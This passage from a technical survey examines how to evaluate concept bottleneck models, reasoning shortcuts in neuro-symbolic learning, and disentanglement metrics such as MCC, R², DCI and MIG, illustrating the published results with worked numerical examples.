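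A CBM with 96.7% concept accuracy on ordinary photographs detected the new attribute only 40.8% of the time and still reported the removed attribute in 48% of the pictures. The best model, a concept embedding model, detected 45.7% of the new attributes. People identified 94.0%, so the pictures were clear enough. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) later ran the test on six kinds of CBM in *CBM-Bench* and found detection rates between 28% and 34%.

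One model in the original study had a separate network for each concept. It never predicted that a removed attribute was present, but it also detected only 0.39% of the new ones, apparently because it predicted "absent" almost every time. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was still 79.4%.

### Does the model look at the right part of the image?

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) raised this question early in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, on training photographs for which the model had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, although they suspected that existing saliency methods might be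 ill-suited to concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, added that the data might be at fault, and that researchers should also test datasets with labels for individual images before concluding that CBMs cannot learn the right features.

One can change the image and measure the effect on the concept score instead of using saliency maps. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, drew images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. They chose each shape independently, so no shape could be predicted from the others. Their networks reached perfect concept accuracy. The researchers then searched for changes outside a concept's own region that would move its score as far as possible. The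 average change was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every network, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers.

This is a worst case, since the search may produce images that would never occur. The seven-layer model did much better when Raman and colleagues blacked out one shape at a time. Its score changed by 0.50 when they covered the relevant shape and by 0.05 when they covered another one. So the network mostly used the right region on ordinary images, even though an adversary could fool it by changing other regions.

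The bird photographs gave a worse result. Covering the relevant body part changed the score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model could apparently infer the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird.

Raman and colleagues also derive a bound that explains why high accuracy permits this. Suppose there are s clues from other concepts, each present in at least a share β of images, and each predicting the tail colour with an error of at most α. Then some predictor that uses only these clues has an error of at most

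α + (1 − β)^s.

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues, β = 0.3 and α = 0.02, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.048, so a predictor could be more than 95% accurate on tail colour without using the tail. Training on more varied combinations of concepts makes the clues less reliable, and in their experiments it made the scores steadier.

Alshami and colleagues scored saliency maps by the share of a map's positive values that fall inside the annotated part. Five of their six models had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on the bird dataset. With Grad-CAM, a common method for making such maps, these five scored only 28% to 40%. With a variant, Guided Grad-CAM, they scored 65% to 68%. Because the score depends so much on the method, the doubts raised about saliency methods in 2021 still apply, and a score means little unless the method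 is reported with it. The size of the part also matters, because a map spread evenly over the image scores 5% for a part that fills 5% of the image.

### Is the evidence for a concept well organised inside the network?

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, look for the filters that support a concept in a network. Filters are the pattern detectors inside the network's layers. They measure how strongly each filter's activation correlates with each concept label, and sort filters that respond alike into 16 groups. They describe the result with three scores.

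Group coherence measures whether the filters in a group correlate most strongly with the same concept. Suppose a group has two filters and its main concept is "black wings". One filter correlates with "black wings" at 0.6, more than with any other concept, so it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. The other correlates with it at 0.3 but most strongly with "black tail", at 0.5, so it scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The group's coherence is the average, 0.8. Concept coverage is the fraction of the filters relevant to a concept that are in its main group. If five filters are relevant to "black wings" and two of them are in its main group, coverage is 0.4. The concept integrity score is the geometric mean of coherence and coverage, √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.57, so it is high only when both are high.

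On the bird dataset, a standard CBM and a concept embedding model had almost the same concept accuracy (90.8% and 91.5%), but their integrity scores were 0.500 and 0.362. Huang and colleagues then trained a CBM with an extra loss term that rewards similar activations within groups and different ones between groups. Its integrity score was higher, at 0.617, and its concept accuracy was 90.6%.

They also removed the background from the test photographs. Concept accuracy fell from 90.8% to 85.3% in the standard CBM and from 90.6% to 85.7% in the regularised one. Task accuracy fell much further, from 65.3% to 36.0% and from 68.7% to 40.2% respectively. The regularised model lost the least accuracy on all three datasets, but each result comes from a single training run, and the differences in concept accuracy are small. Integrity scores also don't consistently predict this robustness. On two datasets,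 the concept embedding model had a lower integrity score than the standard CBM, but its concept accuracy fell less.

The score also depends on the number of groups. For the regularised model, it drops from 0.693 with eight groups to 0.383 with 64. A more basic problem is that the scores use correlations with the labels, so filters that detect a species could be mistaken for a well-organised detector of its wing colour. Leakage is also possible even when both organisation and accuracy are good.

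### Test sets built from known concepts

When a model fails on photographs, the cause may be the model, the labels or the choice of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues separate these causes by using synthetic data. Their program draws robots from nine body parts, each with two basic variants, and a known rule assigns every robot to one of two types. Researchers can make a part rare, withhold one of its variants from training, corrupt its labels, or lower the resolution until nobody can see it. By changing one condition at a time, they can trace a failure to its cause. However, these tasks are simpler than real ones, so a model's scores on them may be too optimistic.

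Average accuracy can hide a useless concept. In the robot example, Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model and a simulated expert correct a CBM's concepts, and each gave the right value about 80% of the time. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, but the language model was at chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correction most often. The language model's corrections brought 11% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, compared with 42% for the expert's.

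Small errors also add up when an answer depends on many concepts. In a second benchmark, the model checks images of completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the model gets at least one concept wrong on 24% of boards (1 − 0.99²⁷). If each is wrong 3% of the time, that rises to 56%. Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar jump when they reduced the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell. Accuracy on each concept fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

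## Can a model give right answers with wrong concepts?

When a neuro-symbolic model trains on answers alone, nothing trains its encoder to output the intended concept values rather than others that lead to the same answer. The model may then learn a reasoning shortcut, such as swapping "red light" and "pedestrian".

### Why the answers do not settle the concepts

An image with a red light and no pedestrian has true concept values (1, 0). The correct answer is "stop", but the OR rule gives "stop" for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the task loss is equally low whichever of these the encoder outputs. The same is true for images with only a pedestrian and for images with both. For an empty road, the encoder must output (0, 0), the only pair that lets the car drive on. An encoder that can treat each combination separately therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 ways to be right every time, only one of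 which is intended. In another, the "red light" unit turns on for anything that should stop the car, and the "pedestrian" unit never turns on.

In general, let β be the function that the rules define from concept values to answers, and let α be the map from true to predicted concept values. The model answers every training example correctly if

β(α(c*)) = β(c*) for every combination c* in the training data.

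A map that satisfies this condition is valid, and every valid map except the identity is a shortcut. If M combinations share an answer, a valid map can send each of them to any of the M, which contributes a factor of M^M to the number of valid maps. The 27 maps above remain valid even with unlimited images covering every combination.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) distinguishes such misread concepts from constraints that a model satisfies trivially. The rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" is true whenever the model detects no pedestrian, so an encoder that never detects one cannot break it. This is a danger mainly when the rules provide the main training signal and few examples have answers.

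### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the prior knowledge, the training data, the loss and the architecture. A small addition task, adapted from theirs, shows how much each matters. The training set has two examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. A single encoder processes each image separately and outputs a value from 0 to 9. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 maps from the four digits to values fit both examples. One of them maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6.

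- **Knowledge:** If the answer were 10 × first digit + second digit, the two answers would be 45 and 32, and only the intended map would be valid.
- **Training data:** Suppose we keep the sum but add the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. The first forces the encoder to read 5 correctly, which then settles 4 and 3, and 3 settles 2. Again one map is left.
- **Loss:** A reconstruction loss makes the model redraw each image from its concept value. It cannot do this if it gives two different digits the same value. With the original two examples, this removes 24 of the 60 maps and leaves 36.
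- **Architecture:** With all four examples, an encoder that reads digits separately has one valid map. A network that sees both images at once may read the 5 differently in each pair, so it can choose any pair of digits with the right sum for each example. That gives 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 possibilities.

### Counting the valid maps for three bits

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks known to allow shortcuts. Its countrss tool counts the valid maps of a task before anyone trains a model. The tool encodes the condition on α as a logical formula and uses a solver to count the formula's solutions.

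In one example, the concepts are three bits, and the answer is either their AND (are all three 1?) or their XOR (is the number of 1s odd?). If each predicted bit is computed from a different true bit, the possible maps from true bits to predicted bits can be counted by hand. There are 3! = 6 ways to pair the bits. Each predicted bit can copy its true bit, flip it, always be 0 or always be 1, which gives 4³ = 64 choices for the three bits and 6 × 64 = 384 maps in total.

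Suppose the training data contain all eight inputs. For AND, a flipped bit or a constant 0 gives the wrong answer on (1, 1, 1), and a constant 1 gives the wrong answer when its true bit is the only 0. All three bits must be copies, which leaves the 6 pairings. XOR depends on every true bit, so no bit can be constant and each must be a copy or a flip. Each flip reverses the answer, so the number of flips must be even. There is one way to flip no bits and there are three ways to flip two, so each of the 6 pairings allows 4 maps, for a total of 24 valid maps.

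With a single training example, each predicted bit is 1 under two of its four functions and 0 under the other two, so half of the 384 maps give the right XOR. For AND, a positive example requires all three predicted bits to be 1, which is true under one map in eight. A negative example rules out only the maps that predict 1 for all three bits, again one in eight.

| Rule | All eight inputs | One positive example | One negative example |
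|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 6 | 48 | 336 |
| XOR | 24 | 192 | 192 |

Bortolotti and colleagues report the same numbers, and their appendix describes the one-to-one pairing of bits as one of the restrictions. Each number includes the intended map, so AND with full data has five shortcuts, all reorderings of the bits. Marconato and colleagues subtract the intended map, so counts from different papers can differ by one. The single-example counts also include some duplicates, because a bit that is always 0 behaves the same whichever true bit it is paired with.

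### What a count depends on

The assumed architecture can change which rule looks more ambiguous. If the encoder can send any of the eight combinations to any other, the M^M rule applies. Seven combinations share the answer "no" under AND, which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 valid maps. XOR splits the combinations four and four, which gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. AND therefore has more than twelve times as many valid maps as XOR, whereas it had a quarter as many under the one-to-one pairing. If instead one shared encoder reads every bit and keeps their order, XOR has no shortcuts, because flipping all three bits reverses the answer.

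Counting also takes a lot of computation. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) prove that deciding whether rules allow only the intended map is coNP-complete and that counting the alternatives is #P-complete. No known algorithm solves all problems of either kind in polynomial time. For complex tasks, countrss therefore estimates the number of alternatives.

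In one example, a model sees four images, showing 0, 1, 2 and 3, and must assign a different one of these values to each. The rules require the first and last values to add up to 3, and the middle two as well. The outer images can take 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, in either order, and the inner images take the other pair, also in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid maps from images to values. Labelling the second image also determines the third, which leaves two valid maps. Takemura and colleagues prove that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, although in the worst case one has to label every ambiguous position.

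For some tasks, a theorem can replace the count. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved in 2023 that training on answers alone is enough to learn the concepts if the same encoder reads each of k parts separately and k copies of the same value give a different answer for each value. Addition of two digits meets this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums. XOR of two bits does not, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. When the condition holds, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error once that error is small. For two digits, cutting the answer error from 4% to 1% halves the bound on the concept error.

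Finally, counting the valid maps treats them all alike, but training favours some of them. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits and found 94 predictions in ten runs that had wrong digits but the right answer. In all 94, the answer was 0, where misreading the other factor doesn't change the product, as when a model reads 0 × 3 as 0 × 8. The rules also allowed such confusions at twelve other answers, but none occurred. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the errors occurred with 7 instead. Most of the 94 were probably ordinary misreadings, since independent errors at the models' own error rates would produce 6.2 such cases per run, compared with the 9.4 observed.

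### Confusion matrices and concept collapse

Given some concept labels, a concept confusion matrix shows what a trained model has learned. Each row is a true combination of concept values, each column is a predicted combination, and each entry is the share of the row's images that received that prediction. Here is the matrix for the car that reports a red light whenever it should stop.

| True combination | Predicted: neither | Predicted: pedestrian only | Predicted: red light only | Predicted: both |
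|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Concept collapse summarises how few of the available combinations a model uses. If the matrix has m columns and p of them contain a non-zero entry, the collapse is

1 − p/m.

In the example, the model uses two of the four columns, so the collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. When some combinations are missing from the test data, rsbench sets m to the number of combinations that occur as either true or predicted values.

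A model can have a collapse of 0 and still get the concepts wrong. An encoder that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian" still uses all four columns, so its collapse is 0. The measure also ignores how often a model uses a column, so a single stray prediction counts as use. Collapse is best read together with concept accuracy or F1, to distinguish a model that merges concepts from one that mixes them up.

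### What trained models do

The 2024 rsbench experiments are a useful baseline. Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, which computes an answer's probability by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations that lead to it, and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. They also tested a CBM with labels for some concepts, an ordinary network and a classifier built on CLIP. The last two have no concept units, so the researchers used TCAV to read out the concepts.

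In one task, MNAdd-EvenOdd, the model adds two handwritten digits, but the training set includes only some pairs of even digits and some pairs of odd digits. DeepProbLog scored an F1 of 0.94 on the sums and 0.06 on the digits. Its collapse was 0.61, so it used only about four of the ten digit values. The CBM had labels for 100 examples, covering the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9, and scored 0.89 on the sums and 0.44 on the digits.

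In a four-bit XOR task, DeepProbLog learned a shortcut with almost no collapse (0.01). It got 99% of the answers right but 51% of the bits. Each bit had its own encoder, so the bits could flip but not swap. The result is close to what the counting argument predicts, because six of the eight ways to flip an even number of four bits flip exactly two, which makes half of the bits wrong.

Shortcuts are most harmful when the rules change. Bortolotti and colleagues trained models on SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. They then tested the models on a scenario in which an ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency.

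| Model | Action F1, original rules | Concept F1 | Action F1, changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| CBM, some concept labels | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP-based classifier | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Every model got worse, but the concept scores don't predict by how much. The CLIP-based classifier had the lowest concept F1 but declined the least. TCAV may have underestimated the CLIP-based model's concepts, since it finds only concepts that a linear classifier can separate. The ordinary network has no explicit rules to replace, so its 46-point drop may reflect outdated rules as well as poor concepts.

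A later comparison isolates the effect of the task better. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) gave DeepProbLog the correct rules for two tasks with the same kind of digit images, and a shared encoder processed each digit separately. Concept F1 was 0.99 when the answer was the sum, which allows no shortcuts in this set-up, but 0.43 when the answer was only whether the sum is odd. Answer F1 was almost perfect in both cases, at 0.98 and 0.99.

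### When the model learns the rules as well

In an ordinary CBM, the label predictor also learns from data, so the model can learn wrong concepts and wrong rules that together give the right labels. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut. They don't count it as an error if a model reorders its concepts or recodes their values, provided that the label predictor undoes the change. Causal representation learning has a similar criterion, identifiability up to permutation and elementwise transformation, but without the condition on the rules.

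Suppose a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even). The encoder can reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, and the label predictor can subtract the second value from the first. The results are 0, 0 and 1, all correct. But for (even, odd), the result is −1, which is not a valid answer. The model has learned simpler concepts and a simpler rule than intended.

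Joint shortcuts far outnumber ordinary ones because a wrong rule can make up for wrong concepts. For this parity task with a small range of digits and full training data, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. They also prove that a model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rules, up to renaming, if no joint shortcut maps each concept combination to a single other combination. The proof assumes that the label predictor never gains confidence by spreading probability over concept combinations with different answers.

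They then trained a CBM on the incomplete set of pairs and tested it on the missing (even, odd) pairs. Some versions had labels for every digit, and some also had rule supervision, which trains the label predictor directly on true digits and their answers.

| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Answer F1, familiar kinds of pairs | Answer F1, (even, odd) pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
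| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The third row shows why accurate concepts don't guarantee correct rules. The encoder had a label for every digit, but the training pairs never included an even digit followed by an odd one, so the label predictor could fit them with many different rules. An evaluator can test the rules separately by feeding true concept values to the label predictor and scoring its answers. On the missing pairs, even the fully supervised model scored only 0.69 on this test, with large differences between runs.

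### Removing shortcuts

Labelling the concepts is the surest remedy, but the labels may have to cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible encoder can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents a method that needs far fewer labels. It represents each concept by a prototype, the average embedding of its labelled examples, and assigns a new image to concepts according to its distance from the prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 4% to 96% on the even-and-odd addition task. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, it rose from 25% to 94%.

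The method works only if images of the same concept form clusters in the embedding space. Such clusters form more easily with handwritten digits than with street scenes. Marconato and colleagues report that neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels have removed all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images.

Another option is to train on a second task that uses the same concepts. In the addition example with 60 valid maps, suppose the model must also predict whether the first digit is greater than the second. Five of the ten pairs for 4 and 5 remain valid, and three of the six for 3 and 2, which leaves 15 maps. If the second task is multiplication instead, four maps are left, because sums and products both ignore order. For example, reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 changes neither. Marconato and colleagues overlook this when they state that the sum and the product together leave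 only the intended map. All three tasks together leave only that map.

Methods that need no labels save annotation effort but remove fewer shortcuts. A reconstruction loss penalises merged concepts but not swapped ones, and it is hard to use on images of whole streets. Contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give altered copies of one image the same concepts and different images different ones, also mainly prevents merging. Entropy maximisation rewards the model for using all concept values evenly, but does not ensure that it uses them correctly. When Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) added these three methods to a CBM on the parity task, none improved the concept or rule scores, even in combination, although contrastive learning did reduce collapse.

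Reducing collapse can still be worthwhile, because an evaluator can repair some of the shortcuts that remain. If a model consistently outputs 8 for a 4 and 4 for an 8, the evaluator can use a few labels to rename the two values correctly. Renaming cannot help if the model outputs 6 for both, because the output no longer distinguishes them.

### Models that know which concepts are unreliable

When shortcuts remain, a model can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. Suppose two encoders both make the car stop correctly. For an image with a red light and no pedestrian, one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Averaging their distributions over pairs gives each of these two pairs a probability of 0.5. The averaged model is maximally uncertain about both concepts, but it still predicts "stop" with probability 1.

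Many neuro-symbolic models can't represent this average, because they store a separate probability for each concept and treat the concepts as independent. With 0.5 for "red light" and 0.5 for "pedestrian", such a model gives the empty road a probability of 0.25 and "stop" only 0.75. The task loss penalises this, so training pushes the probability of at least one concept towards 1, whether or not it is the right concept.

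BEARS (Marconato et al., 2024) avoids the problem by training an ensemble, usually of five to ten encoders, with an extra loss term that pushes the encoders toward different shortcuts. They should then disagree about red lights and pedestrians but agree about green lights, which the rules constrain more tightly. Comparing the encoders also tests for shortcuts without concept labels. If their answers are equally accurate but they disagree on a concept, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence, since they may all have learned the same shortcut. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones. In experiments it matched or improved on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

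BEARS was designed for models with fixed rules, and it helps less when the model learns the rules. On the parity task, Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) added BEARS to a version of DeepProbLog with a learned label predictor. Concept F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.30 and collapse fell from 0.80 to 0.22, but the rule score fell from 0.50 to 0.36.

The uncertainty can also guide annotation. A person labels the concepts on which the ensemble's predictions differ most, instead of labelling images at random. Marconato and colleagues report that this deals with shortcuts using fewer labels than choosing concepts by a single model's uncertainty, because a single model often has high confidence in concepts it predicts wrongly.

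## Has the model recovered the factors that produced the data?

In causal representation learning, an encoder is acceptable even if it swaps the units for "red light" and "pedestrian". Scores should therefore not change when units are reordered or rescaled, but should fall when a unit mixes two factors. To compute these scores, an evaluator needs the true factor values z₁, …, z_d and the encoder's unit values ẑ₁, …, ẑ_m for each test example.

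Most of these tests use simulators, because the true factors behind an ordinary photograph can't be read from the image. Older benchmarks use simple scenes, such as a swinging pendulum, and usually have no more than ten factors. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos made with rendering software from games and animation. They cover 24 scenes, from a ball rolling up a slope to city traffic, with between 3 and 129 known factors per scene.

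### MCC, R² and DCI

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the most popular score. The evaluator correlates every factor with every unit, takes absolute values, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total. The MCC is the average absolute correlation over those pairs. Suppose temperature correlates at 0.2 with unit 1 and at −0.9 with unit 2, while current correlates at 0.8 with unit 1 and at 0.3 with unit 2. Pairing temperature with unit 2 and current with unit 1 gives a total of 1.7, against 0.5 for the alternative, so the MCC is 0.85.

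An encoder that only reorders and rescales the factors has an MCC of 1. MCC usually uses Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. A unit that outputs the cube of a normally distributed factor has a Pearson correlation of only 0.77 with that factor, even though the factor can be computed exactly from the output. Spearman correlation is 1 in this case because it compares ranks. The Pearson version therefore tests whether the factors are recovered up to order and scale, while the Spearman version also allows for monotonic nonlinear changes to each factor.

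R² comes from a probe that predicts a factor from all the units together:

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction error) / (variance of the factor).

If a factor has a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, R² is 0.75. Evaluators compute it on examples that the probe has not seen and average it over the factors. R² is negative if the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean. A linear probe can undo any affine map, so linear R² measures recovery up to an affine map and can't distinguish an encoder that keeps the factors separate from one that mixes them linearly. With a nonlinear probe, R² shows only whether the units contain the information in some form.

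DCI, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It also trains probes to predict the factors, but the evaluator then checks which units each probe relies on. The result is an importance matrix R, in which R_ij is the contribution of unit i to predicting factor j. To get the disentanglement of unit i, the evaluator divides row i by its sum, which gives shares p, and computes

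D_i = 1 − H(p) / log d,

where H is the entropy of the shares. D_i is 1 if the unit helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score, DCI-D, is an average in which units with more total importance count more.

Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, to see whether each factor needs only one unit. Informativeness is the accuracy of the probes. An encoder that stores two directions as their sines and cosines has a disentanglement of 1, since each of its four units encodes only one factor. Its completeness is 0.5 if the probes rely equally on sine and cosine.

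These numbers depend on the probe. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) fits gradient-boosted trees, which sum the predictions of many small decision trees, to 10,000 examples and tests them on 5,000. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) warns that importances taken from such classifiers can vary randomly. *DCI-ES* (2022) says that informativeness is accurate only if the probe is powerful enough to extract everything the units contain about a factor.

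*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to the entropy itself, because it can give a low score to a unit that represents one factor well and all the others equally poorly. With ten factors, a unit that has 82% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of the other nine gets a disentanglement score of 0.62. If the remaining 18% is all on one other factor, the score rises to 0.80, although many people would consider that unit worse.

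The table shows the three scores for encoders of two normally distributed factors, each with variance 1. For DCI-D, the importances are the absolute coefficients of a linear probe.

| Units | Correlation between z₁ and z₂ | MCC (Pearson) | R² (linear) | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −z₂ and 2z₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁³ and z₂³ | 0 | 0.775 | 0.60 | 1 |
| z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂ | 0 | 0.894 | 1 | 0.08 |
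| z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂ | 0.9 | 0.989 | 1 | 0.08 |
| z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ | 0 | 0.707 | 1 | 0 |
| z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ | 0.9 | 0.599 | 1 | 0 |

The encoder that outputs cubes separates the factors completely, but its Pearson MCC is lower than that of the encoder in the third row, which mixes them. Someone who compared the two by Pearson MCC alone would wrongly choose the third-row encoder.

### Scores based on mutual information

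The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more mutual information the best unit for a factor has with it than the second-best unit does, divided by the factor's entropy and averaged over all factors. Suppose "red light" and "pedestrian" are independent coin flips, unit 1 copies "red light", and unit 2 indicates whether the car must stop. Unit 1 provides 1 bit about "red light" and unit 2 provides 0.311 bits, so the gap is 0.689. For "pedestrian", unit 1 provides nothing and unit 2 provides 0.311 bits, so the gap is 0.311. The MIG is the average of the two gaps, 0.5.

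InfoMEC, from 2023, consists of three scores based on information: modularity, explicitness and compactness. They correspond roughly to disentanglement, informativeness and completeness in DCI.

DCI and MIG are uncommon in practice. Joshi and colleagues searched the literature from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and the related field of nonlinear independent component analysis. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 used MCC, nine used R², two used DCI and none used MIG. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) and *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) also use MCC for single factors and R² for groups of factors.

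### Correlated factors can hide mixing

In the third and fourth rows of the table, the encoder is the same and only the data differ. If ρ is the correlation between the two factors, then z₁ and its unit correlate at

(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

This is 1/1.118 = 0.894 at ρ = 0 and 1.45/1.466 = 0.989 at ρ = 0.9. When the factors are strongly correlated, adding some of z₂ to z₁ hardly changes how z₁ varies, so a mixture of the two looks like z₁ alone.

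Joshi and colleagues studied such effects systematically. They did not train any encoders. They sampled factor values and computed the units from them with a formula, so they knew exactly what each encoder had recovered, and any wrong score was the metric's fault. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples. They require a good metric to have four properties:

- It gives an encoder the same score however strongly the factors are correlated.
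- It gives a full score if the encoder keeps every factor that can vary independently, and a lower one if any of these is missing.
- It gives the same score when the encoder has extra units but recovers the same factors equally well.
- It gives a score near 0 to an encoder that outputs random noise.

None of the metrics they tested has all four. When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC reached 0.97 for an encoder that mixed them.

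Joshi and colleagues also state that the MCC of a linearly mixing encoder tends to 1 as the correlation approaches either 1 or −1. Their appendix derives this for a symmetric mixture like the one above, with a weight between 0 and 1 in place of 0.5. It isn't true of every mixture. For the units z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the MCC is

½ [√((1 + ρ)/2) + √((1 − ρ)/2)],

which falls from 0.707 at ρ = 0 to 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. The sum then correlates almost perfectly with both factors, but the difference correlates with neither. This is hardly an exotic case: Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, use half the sum and half the difference as their standard example of an entangled representation.

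Correlation between factors makes the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) unreliable in both directions, although inflation is the more common danger. As the correlation ρ between two factors z₁ and z₂ approaches 1, z₂ becomes nearly equal to z₁. A unit az₁ + bz₂ then becomes nearly (a + b)z₁, so it correlates almost perfectly with both factors unless a + b = 0. The MCC therefore tends to 1 if no unit has weights that add up to zero. As ρ approaches −1, the MCC tends to 1 if no unit has equal weights. Exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation can also lower a unit's correlation with a factor. The unit z₁ − 0.9z₂ correlates with z₁ at 0.74 when ρ = 0 but at only 0.44 when ρ = 0.9.

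DCI-D has a different weakness. In the table it is 0.08 at both correlations, so the higher correlation doesn't raise it, but a score this low is hard to distinguish from that of an encoder that has learned nothing. Joshi and colleagues found scores near zero even for moderate mixing. DCI-D can also give a perfect encoder a lower score than it deserves. If one factor is the cube of another, the unit for either factor predicts both, so a flexible probe may spread the importance over the two units.

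MIG penalises perfect encoders more heavily. Suppose two yes-or-no factors are each true half the time and agree in 90% of cases, and each has a unit that copies it. The unit for one factor then carries 0.531 bits of information about the other, so MIG is only 0.469 even though each unit copies only one factor. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, the MIG of a perfect encoder fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99.

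Almudévar and Ortega (2024) argue in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* that a score should account for correlation between factors. For example, a unit for the shape of a fruit may also pick up some colour. Since banana-shaped fruits are nearly always yellow, the unit still carries almost nothing beyond shape, and they want its score to rise as the two factors become more dependent. They propose two scores. Minimality is the share of a unit's information that concerns its factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the unit holds. The two copying units above score 1 on both.

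They tested these scores on 36 encoders for each of three image datasets. Sufficiency predicted how accurately a classifier could recover the factors from 1,000 examples, and minimality predicted how well the units ignored changes to other factors. Both relationships stayed stable when they made the factors more dependent on one another, while the relationships for most other metrics weakened or fluctuated.

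The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. A shape unit that also responds to colour is a serious problem mainly when the correlation between the two may break in future data, as in the pictures of a blue jay with a yellow crown. In that case, a score that rises with the correlation is misleading, because the encoder will behave just as badly on the new pictures.

### Missing factors and extra units

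To test whether metrics detect missing factors, Joshi and colleagues built encoders that copied only some of ten independent factors. They got an MCC of 1 even when nine of the ten were missing, because they averaged only over the matched pairs. Averaging over all ten factors would give 0.1. A paper that reports MCC for an encoder with fewer units than factors should state which average it uses.

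R² falls when an encoder drops independent factors, because no probe can predict them. If the encoder keeps only one factor out of ten, the average R² is 0.1. But if the factors are correlated, the probe can partly predict the missing ones from those the encoder kept. For an encoder that keeps z₁ and drops z₂, the average R² is 0.5 when the two factors are independent and (1 + 0.81)/2 = 0.905 when their correlation is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors and list it as unaffected by correlation, but it is unaffected only when the encoder keeps all the factors.

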